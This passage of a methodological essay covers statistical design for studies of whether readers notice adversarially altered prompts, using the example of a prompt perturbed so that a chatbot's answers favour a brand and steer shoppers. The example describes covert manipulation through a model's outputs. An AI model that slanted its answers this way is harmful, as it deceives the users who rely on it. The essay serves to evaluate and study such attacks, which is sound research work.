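SE² = σ(q)² / R + σ(u)² / T + 4σ(e)² / (R × T),

where R is the number of readers, T is the number of text pairs, and each σ is the standard deviation of the corresponding term in the model. Adding readers shrinks the first and last parts. The middle part depends only on the number of texts, so the standard error can never fall below σ(u)/√T.

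Suppose an attack makes some prompts clearer and others less clear, with an average effect of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Readers' reactions to alterations also have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the remaining noise has a standard deviation of 1 point. The table shows approximately how often a study would find equivalence with a margin of 0.4 points.

| Readers | 8 text pairs | 20 text pairs | 40 text pairs |
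|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16% | 69% | 93% |
| 200 | 29% | 88% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 34% | 92% | over 99% |
| Unlimited | 35% | 93% | over 99% |

With eight pairs, the power is at most about 35 percent, however many readers take part. If 1,000 readers each judge eight pairs, researchers get 8,000 judgments but will probably learn nothing definite about the attack. They will very likely get a definite result from 50 readers who each judge 40 pairs, which is only 2,000 judgments.

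Suppose the attack lowers clarity by 0.4 points on average, so that a correct test should declare equivalence at most 5 percent of the time. A researcher shows eight pairs to 1,000 readers and analyses the answers as though only readers varied. The calculated standard error is about 0.03 points, but the true one is 0.18, and the study declares equivalence about 40 percent of the time. Adding readers pushes this error rate towards 50 percent, because the study measures the average drop for those eight pairs more precisely, and that drop is less than 0.4 points in about half of all possible sets of eight.

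The same problem arises if the model fails to converge, meaning the software cannot find a stable solution. Judd and colleagues generally recommend including every random effect that the design allows, and dropping the more elaborate ones only if the model won't fit otherwise. A study meant to show equivalence needs to keep uⱼ, because without it the analysis ignores how much the alterations differ and usually produces a narrower interval.

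### Spreading readers over more texts

Readers tire, so nobody can judge hundreds of prompts, but different participants can judge different ones. In an example from Judd and colleagues, 30 participants give 15 responses each. The study uses 15 items if everybody judges the same ones and 450 if each participant gets a different set. With the rest of the design unchanged, statistical power is always at least as high with different sets as with shared items. A compromise is to split the participants into three groups of ten and give each group its own 15 items, for a total of 45.

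Researchers who study adversarial text have little excuse for small samples of texts, unless each pair needs checking by hand. An attack program can produce 450 perturbed prompts overnight, whereas finding 450 suitable faces or stories may be impossible.

This is especially useful with uninstructed readers, who can give only one usable answer each. A study with 155 readers per group can assign each of its 310 readers a prompt from a different pair. Each answer then comes from a new reader and concerns a new text, so the result of the ordinary two-group test generalises to both readers and texts. The sample size in the first table stays the same, because the variance of independent yes/no answers depends only on the overall rate.

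An overall noticing rate does not show which prompts are conspicuous. A rate of 12 percent could mean that a few readers notice each prompt, or that almost all readers notice one prompt in ten. Both an attacker and a service that screens prompts would want to know which. Ten readers per prompt are too few to estimate any single prompt's rate precisely, but enough to identify the most conspicuous prompts.

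Anyone who repeats the study should also choose new texts. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that a replication should use a new but comparable sample of stimuli, often a larger one, to make sure the original result did not depend on peculiarities of the first set. If new readers see the same three prompts, any effect of those prompts' peculiarities will appear again.

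### Several outcomes at once

Studies of whether people notice alterations usually measure more than one outcome, as in the shopping study by Lin and colleagues, which used eight measures. How to handle multiple outcomes depends on the claim being tested.

A researcher who calls an alteration invisible only when the texts are equivalent on *every* measure can keep each test's error rate at 5 percent without correction. To make a false claim, the researcher would have to find equivalence on a measure that really differs by more than its margin, and the test on that measure already limits this error to 5 percent. Statisticians call this the intersection-union principle, and it is also why TOST can combine two tests without correction.

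*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) makes a joint claim of this kind about eight language models, based on equivalence tests for all 28 pairs. The margin was set in advance at 5 percentage points, and the paper also reports results for 3 and 7 points as a check. Results for extra margins are informative as long as the conclusion is based on the original one.

Requiring every test to show equivalence lowers the study's power. If each of eight independent tests has a power of 80 percent, all eight succeed about 17 percent of the time (0.8⁸). Answers from the same people are usually correlated, so the real probability lies between 17 and 80 percent. To be safe, the researcher can give each test a power of 97.2 percent, which brings the joint power to 80 percent even if the tests are independent. With a margin of half a standard deviation, this raises the number of readers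 per group from 69 to 119.

The simulations in *Testing for equivalence* (2018) show that intersection-union methods are generally poor at detecting true equivalence. *Multivariate Adjustments for Average Equivalence Testing* (2024) confirms that power falls rapidly as outcomes are added, especially when some of them are very variable. It proposes adjusting the significance level for the sample size and the correlations between outcomes, which always gives more power than the standard procedure. Researchers can reasonably use this adjustment if they specify it in advance, but recruiting 50 more readers per group is easier to explain.

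If the researcher would instead claim success after finding equivalence on *any* measure, the chance of at least one false finding of equivalence can reach 34 percent with eight independent tests at 5 percent. The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the error rate by the number of tests. Each test then has to succeed at 0.625 percent, so a 98.75 percent confidence interval has to fit inside the margin. This requires 115 readers per group for 80 percent power on one measure with a margin of half a standard deviation.

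"Equivalent on six of eight measures" falls between these two claims, but readers tend to take it as support for the stronger one. The two measures that did not show equivalence might be the only ones about whether participants noticed the alterations.

### What false-discovery-rate control guarantees

Researchers with many tests often control the false discovery rate instead. The usual method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, is to rank the p-values from smallest to largest, find the highest rank k at which the p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, where m is the number of tests, and accept every result up to that rank. Under suitable assumptions about how the tests depend on each other, at most 5 percent of the accepted results are false on average over many studies.

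In equivalence tests, controlling the false discovery rate at 5% limits the expected share of false claims of equivalence to 5%. If a study declares 40 equivalences, about two of them could be false, and the method does not identify which. It therefore does not guarantee that the whole list, or any particular comparison on it, is right.

The result for one measure also depends on which other measures the researcher includes. Suppose a study has two questions about noticing, with equivalence p-values of 0.04 and 0.60. The smaller one has to be below 0.025, so neither passes. If the researcher adds six quality ratings with p-values below 0.001, the 0.04 moves to rank 7 of 8, where the threshold is 0.044. The alteration then passes on that question, even though the data on noticing are the same.

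A worse mistake is to correct only the difference tests and treat only the differences that remain significant as visible to readers. Correction guards against falsely claiming that readers noticed something, but it doesn't guard against falsely claiming that they noticed nothing. With eight difference tests, a p-value of 0.02 for the "stood out" question may no longer be significant after correction, which would make the attack look less conspicuous.

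It is usually better to name one primary outcome, preferably a question about noticing, and calculate the sample size for it. Researchers can then report the other measures descriptively, with their intervals.

### What to fix before collecting data

A preregistration is a dated public plan that the researcher files before seeing any data. For an equivalence study of altered text, it must specify the equivalence margin and every other choice that could affect whether the confidence interval falls within that margin.

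- **The claim.** Which attack, which readers, whether they know that they are looking for alterations, and whether the conclusion covers these texts only or everything the attack produces.
- **The texts.** How many pairs there are, how the researcher selects them, and who reads which version.
- **The outcome.** The exact wording and order of the questions, which one is primary, and whether the claim requires equivalence on all measures or on one.
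- **The margin.** Its size and unit, the reason for it, and whether the test has one side or two.
- **The analysis.** The error rate, the type of interval, the full model, and which terms the researcher may drop if it does not converge.
- **The sample size.** The true difference and variation between texts that it assumes, and when recruitment stops. Someone who keeps adding readers until the interval fits will declare equivalence too often, unless the plan includes interim tests with stricter limits.
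- **Exclusions and the positive control.** Which readers the researcher will remove, and how often the others must notice the obvious alteration for the study to count.

An equivalence test is confirmatory only if its exact procedure was preregistered. *Welfare-Maximizing Pooled Testing* (2022) preregistered the expectation that a testing scheme would leave participants' wellbeing unchanged, but not the exact equivalence procedure, so it presents its TOST results as complementary evidence. For stress, the test failed at the chosen margin (p = 0.079), and the paper reports this along with the margin at which it would have succeeded, 0.6 standard deviations.

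## When behaviour shifts and nobody reports noticing

Suppose more people choose an Xbox after using the perturbed console prompt than after using the base text, and hardly anyone reports that something stood out. A paper might then claim that the attack influenced people without their awareness. This is a stronger claim than saying the change was invisible, because it combines evidence that behaviour changed with a null result about awareness. Psychologists have argued about this inference for decades, mostly in research on pictures shown too briefly to see and on patterns that people seem to learn without realising it.

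### What exactly did they miss?

A shopper can fail to notice that somebody altered the prompt, that the chatbot's answer favours a brand, or that the answer changed her choice.

The altered wording affects the model, and the shopper then decides based on the model's answer. Lin and colleagues found that the model's answers shift. Even if a study also finds that readers overlook the altered words, it has not yet shown any unconscious influence on people. Those two results may be all an attacker needs, but a claim that shoppers were swayed requires a record of what they choose. Researchers can also test whether readers notice slanted answers, provided they show them many answers from each prompt.

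It is much harder to test whether people know that an answer changed their choice. Suppose 40 of every 100 shoppers choose an Xbox after the base prompt and 50 of every 100 after the perturbed one. If the alteration put nobody off choosing an Xbox, 40 of those 50 would have chosen one anyway. Those 40 are right to say that the alteration made no difference to them, but the data can't distinguish them from the other ten. Stafford (2014), in *The perspectival shift*, objects to studies that find an influence by comparing group averages and then ascribe it to the reasoning of individual participants. A study can still detect mistakes in aggregate. If all 50 insist that they would have chosen an Xbox whatever the answer said, about ten of them must be wrong.

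### Four requirements for an awareness measure

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, reviewed several areas of research and found little convincing evidence that unconscious influences affect decisions. Much of their criticism concerns how researchers measured awareness. They set out four criteria for such measures, all of which are hard to meet with a survey that asks afterwards whether anything stood out.

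| Criterion | What it requires | Problem with "Did anything stand out?" |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Factors that don't affect the behaviour should not affect the answer | Wanting to seem polite or attentive can change the answer but not the choice of console |
| Relevance | The question targets only information that matters to the behaviour | "Anything" includes typos and layout, and a question about the prompt ignores the chatbot's answer |
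| Immediacy | People answer during the behaviour or as soon as possible afterwards | By the end of a survey, people may have forgotten a phrase |
| Sensitivity | People have the best conditions for recall, such as the cues they had when they acted | People who answer from memory no longer have the text in front of them |

(Sensitivity in this list concerns the conditions for recall and should not be confused with d'.)

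Researchers can solve the last two problems by asking early and leaving the text on the screen. A base-text group helps with the first two, though researchers still can't tell from it who noticed something and kept quiet.

Relevance is the trickiest requirement, as an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson shows. They asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People tended to choose the pair on the far right, but said they chose it for its quality and did not mention its position. Newell and Shanks reply that position probably wasn't the reason for these choices. People usually look from left to right, and someone who judges by quality and prefers each new pair as long as it is no worse than the last will end up with the one on the right.

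Likewise, a shopper who says she chose the Xbox because the answer praised its games may have given her true reason. The swapped words affected what she read, so her not mentioning them isn't evidence that she was influenced unconsciously.

### Weak tests of awareness

In experiments on contextual cuing, people search for a letter T among many Ls. Some arrangements of letters repeat, and people gradually get faster at finding the T in those than in new ones. Afterwards, researchers typically ask them which arrangements they have seen before. If their answers are no better than chance, the researchers usually conclude that the learning was unconscious.

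Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks (2015), in *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning*, collected 181 awareness tests from 73 such studies. Only 21.5 percent of the tests were significant, but about 5 percent would have been significant by chance if nobody had been aware of the arrangements. For the 96 tests with enough detail, the pooled effect was 0.31 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.24 to 0.37). The median test had 16 participants, which gives about a 21 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size. An 80 percent chance would take 84 participants.

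Even with the significant tests excluded, the pooled effect was 0.16 (0.10 to 0.22). *Regressive research* reports that this figure comes from 67 experiments that had all concluded that participants were unaware.

The awareness tests were also short, rarely with more than 24 or 40 questions, whereas researchers measured learning with reaction times from hundreds of trials. In one experiment that Vadillo and colleagues cite, a measure of awareness that was not significant with 24 trials became significant with 96. A short test easily misses partial knowledge. Someone who recognises 2 of 12 repeated arrangements and guesses the rest will call about 58 percent of the repeated arrangements "old", compared with 50 percent of the new ones.

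The figure of 0.31 may overstate awareness, because papers often omitted the details of non-significant tests. A Bayesian analysis of the same 96 tests found that most favoured the absence of awareness, though never strongly. *Task-based memory systems in contextual-cueing of visual search and explicit recognition* reports that Colagiuri and Livesey later found no relationship between learning and awareness in very large samples. Researchers therefore still dispute whether this kind of learning is conscious, despite dozens of null results from small samples.

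Research on prompt attacks is prone to the same imbalance. Lin and colleagues collected 1,000 answers to each version of the console prompt, but had only about 70 readers in each group. Here too, a weak test of noticing helps researchers who want to show that a change goes unnoticed. Sher and Winkielman (2014) write that research on unconscious processing has its own perverse incentives, and Rothkirch and Hesselmann (2017), in *What We Talk about When We Talk about Unconscious Processing*, argue that flexible choices of measures inevitably lead researchers to overestimate such processing.

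### Two results are not a comparison

Even with a good awareness test, researchers can't conclude that behaviour shifted without awareness unless they directly compare the test result with the behavioural result. Meyen, Zerweck and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing Research on Unconscious Priming*, illustrate the mistake with the weights of newborn babies. Boys weigh slightly more than girls on average, so someone who knows only a baby's weight can guess its sex correctly about 55 percent of the time (d' = 0.25), only slightly better than chance. Yet the average weights of 3,000 boys and 3,000 girls differ very clearly. A researcher who saw the poor guesses and the clear difference in averages might conclude that the weights contained information the guessers lacked, even though the guessers used those same weights.

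Averaging over thousands of trials can make a tiny effect highly significant, while d' describes how well people do on a single trial. Meyen and colleagues therefore convert both the behavioural and the noticing results to d' and test the difference. For reaction times, they split each participant's trials into a faster and a slower half and calculate how well this split predicts which trials were expected to be fast.

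In a repeat of a famous experiment, a number flashed up for about a twenty-fourth of a second before a clearly visible one. People had to say whether the visible number was above or below five, and they answered 12 milliseconds faster when the hidden number was on the same side of five (p < 0.001). But sensitivity to the hidden number (d') was 0.25 when calculated from reaction times and 0.26 when calculated from people's direct guesses, so there was no sign that the hidden number influenced people more than they could report.

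Meyen and colleagues then reanalysed 44 comparisons from 15 influential studies, in all of which the researchers had claimed that the indirect measure was more sensitive. Only 8 comparisons showed a significant difference in favour of the indirect measure, and one showed a significant difference in favour of the direct measure. The other 35 were inconclusive, so they don't show that the two measures were equally sensitive, and Meyen and colleagues don't claim that they do.

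The same comparison is possible for the console prompt. In an imaginary study with 250 readers per group, the results might be:

| Outcome | Base | Perturbed | p-value | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses an Xbox | 40% | 50% | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Says that something stood out | 10% | 14% | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The d' for choices measures how well an observer could tell from a shopper's choice which version she had used. The result for choices is significant and the result for reports is not, but the two d' values differ by only 0.05. If we treat choices and reports as independent, the 95 percent interval for that difference runs from about −0.31 to +0.41. The study is evidence that the prompt changed what people chose, but not that choices were more sensitive to the alteration than reports were.

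### Keeping only the people who noticed nothing

Researchers sometimes try to avoid the problem by excluding participants who showed awareness and checking whether the rest were still influenced. This would work if the awareness test were perfect.

A reader who can pick the altered text from a pair 60 percent of the time has a 37 percent chance of getting five or fewer right on ten pairs. If she does, a researcher who keeps only people at or below chance would count her as unaware, although she would average six on the next ten pairs. This is regression to the mean, in which people selected for extreme scores on a noisy test tend to score closer to the group average on a second test.

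Vadillo and colleagues simulated 1,000 people in whom a single memory, with strength s, produced both the learning effect and the awareness score:

speed gain in milliseconds = 100s + 30e₁

awareness = 0.30s + e₂

The average of s is 1, and e₁ and e₂ are independent noise. The simulated people responded 100 milliseconds faster on average. Among those who scored at or below chance on awareness, the average gain was still about 70 milliseconds, although the simulation contains no separate unconscious memory.

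Excluding participants who do well on the awareness task also affects published results. Five of the 15 studies that Meyen and colleagues reanalysed had done this, and those five produced some of the largest apparent advantages for unconscious processing.

Analysing only the shoppers who said that nothing stood out would have the same flaw. Suppose that 30 percent of shoppers notice a slanted answer, but only half of them say so. The slant makes those who notice it 20 percentage points more likely to choose an Xbox and has no effect on anyone else. Of every 100 shoppers, 85 will say that they noticed nothing, but 15 of those 85 did notice. The supposedly unaware group will then show a shift of about 3.5 points, all of it from people who noticed the slant.

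### What defenders of unconscious influence reply

In *Why decision making may not require awareness*, McLaren, Dunn and colleagues object to the demand for immediacy because asking people about a task while they do it may lead them to adopt a conscious strategy they would not otherwise use. Newell and Shanks cite an experiment in which such questions made no difference to performance, but McLaren and colleagues point out that this is itself a null result.

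They also ran experiments in which people learned by trial and error to sort green squares that differed slightly in brightness or hue. People who worked out what mattered did better and better as the squares became more extreme. Those who could not name the relevant feature showed a different pattern, similar to that of pigeons. This difference is more persuasive than a null score on an awareness test, because a weak test alone would not obviously produce two patterns.

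In a commentary published alongside it, Ogilvie and Carruthers (2014) argue that knowing something after a decision does not prove that the knowledge was conscious, or had any effect, when the person decided. A question about bias can prompt a shopper to go back to the chatbot's answer and look for bias, so questions asked after the decision can overstate awareness as well as understate it.

Forced-choice questions have a similar weakness. People can often tell apart stimuli that they rate as invisible. Micher, Mazenko and Lamy (2024), in *Unconscious Processing Contaminates Objective Measures of Conscious Perception*, attribute this to unconscious processing. If they are right, a d' above zero shows that people have some information about the alteration, but not necessarily that they are conscious of it.

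Some stricter tests have found evidence for unconscious influence. *Evidence for unconscious priming using a Bayesian single-subject approach* tested six people over many sessions, trained them thoroughly in the awareness task and compared the awareness and priming measures directly. Three showed an advantage consistent with unconscious influence, assuming that the awareness task was at least as sensitive as the priming task. In *Is it possible to make unconscious inferences?*, people who saw masked stimuli got 58 percent of simple decisions right and 54 percent of intermediate ones, but were not reliably above chance on complex ones. So even the favourable evidence gives little support for the idea that subtle cues unconsciously steer a decision as complicated as buying a console.

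The most recent attempt at agreement is Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues (2025), in *Studying unconscious processing*. A group of 32 researchers with a wide range of views voted on how to run such studies. They made ten recommendations, each with the support of at least two thirds of the group, and listed nine questions on which they could not agree. Several of the recommendations suit a study of altered text:

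- Ask people what they noticed, and also give them a forced choice about the feature that is supposed to influence them.
- Include cases in which that feature is absent.
- Collect enough data on awareness. In 12 studies that the group cites, the awareness task had 82 trials on average and the behavioural measure 335.
- Explain why people whom the test wrongly classified as unaware cannot account for the result.

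The group did not agree on whether researchers must compare the two measures directly. One objection is that turning reaction times into two categories discards information and may hide a real effect. The guidance also excludes cases where people plainly see something without knowing that it affects them. A prompt on a screen is such a case, so the recommendations apply to prompt studies only by analogy.

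### One reader in twenty

A few skilled readers can disappear in a forced-choice average just as they can in an average noticing rate. If 5 percent of readers always pick the altered text from a pair and the others guess, the overall accuracy is

0.05 × 100% + 0.95 × 50% = 52.5%.

If one reader in twenty always spots the altered text and the rest guess between two options, average accuracy is 52.5 percent. With about 2,500 independent answers, a study could usually show that this is below a limit of 55 percent. The paper could then report that readers are practically at chance, even though some of them are never fooled.

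If each reader judges only one pair, the data look the same whether a few readers always spot the change or all readers are slightly better than chance. Giving each reader several pairs makes it possible to distinguish the two cases. The next table shows how many perfect scores to expect from 200 readers, of whom 10 always spot the change.

| Pairs per reader | Perfect scores from people who always spot it | Perfect scores from guessers |
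|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 95 |
| 5 | 10 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 10 | below 0.001 |

Twenty pairs are also enough to set a useful upper limit on the share of readers who always spot the change. If 59 randomly chosen readers take the test and none scores like such a reader, the researcher can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the share is below 5 percent in the population sampled.

People who are good but not perfect are harder to identify. If the ten detectors were right 75 percent of the time, about six of them would get 15 or more of 20 pairs right, but so would about four lucky guessers. A second test with new pairs would separate the two groups, since the guessers would get only about half right. The researcher should also look at the scores for each pair, since a few conspicuous pairs could produce the same average.

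This method requires instructed readers, so it shows who could notice a change rather than who would notice it while shopping.

### Measuring choices and noticing in the same way

To test whether an altered prompt sways shoppers more than they can tell, a study should measure choice and awareness in the same people, using the same text and the same kind of answer.

Each participant reads an answer to either the base or the perturbed prompt, drawn at random from a large stock, and then chooses a console. Questions about awareness come only after the choice, so they can't affect it. With the answer still on the screen, participants say whether anything stood out. The researcher then tells them that half of the participants read answers to a prompt altered to favour a brand, and asks them to guess which half they are in.

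The choice (Xbox or another console) and the guess (altered or unaltered) each have two values, so the researcher can calculate d' the same way for both. The objection about discarding information does not apply, because the choice was never a continuous measurement.

Equal numbers of answers don't guarantee equal precision. If 10 percent of readers in both groups say that something stood out, the d' for that question has nearly twice the variance of the d' for choices between 40 and 50 percent. A forced guess avoids this, because people who cannot tell will split more or less evenly. Suppose that the true d' is 0.25 for choices and zero for guesses. Showing that the two differ, with 80 percent power, then takes about 770 readers per group, compared with about 1,100 for the "stood out" question. (Both figures treat a person's two answers as independent.)

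A claim of influence without awareness needs three results: a shift in choices, a d' for guesses that is equivalent to zero within a margin fixed in advance, and a significantly larger d' for choices than for guesses. With 770 readers per group and a margin of 0.2, the equivalence test has about 86 percent power. The analysis should include everyone, whatever they said they noticed. If the study finds only a shift in choices, it shows that the prompt influenced people but leaves open whether they were aware of it.

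A separate panel of at least 59 readers, who know to look for alterations, should judge 20 pairs of base and perturbed prompts. Their individual scores would show whether a few people could recognise the attack whenever they looked for it, even if d' in the main study is near zero.
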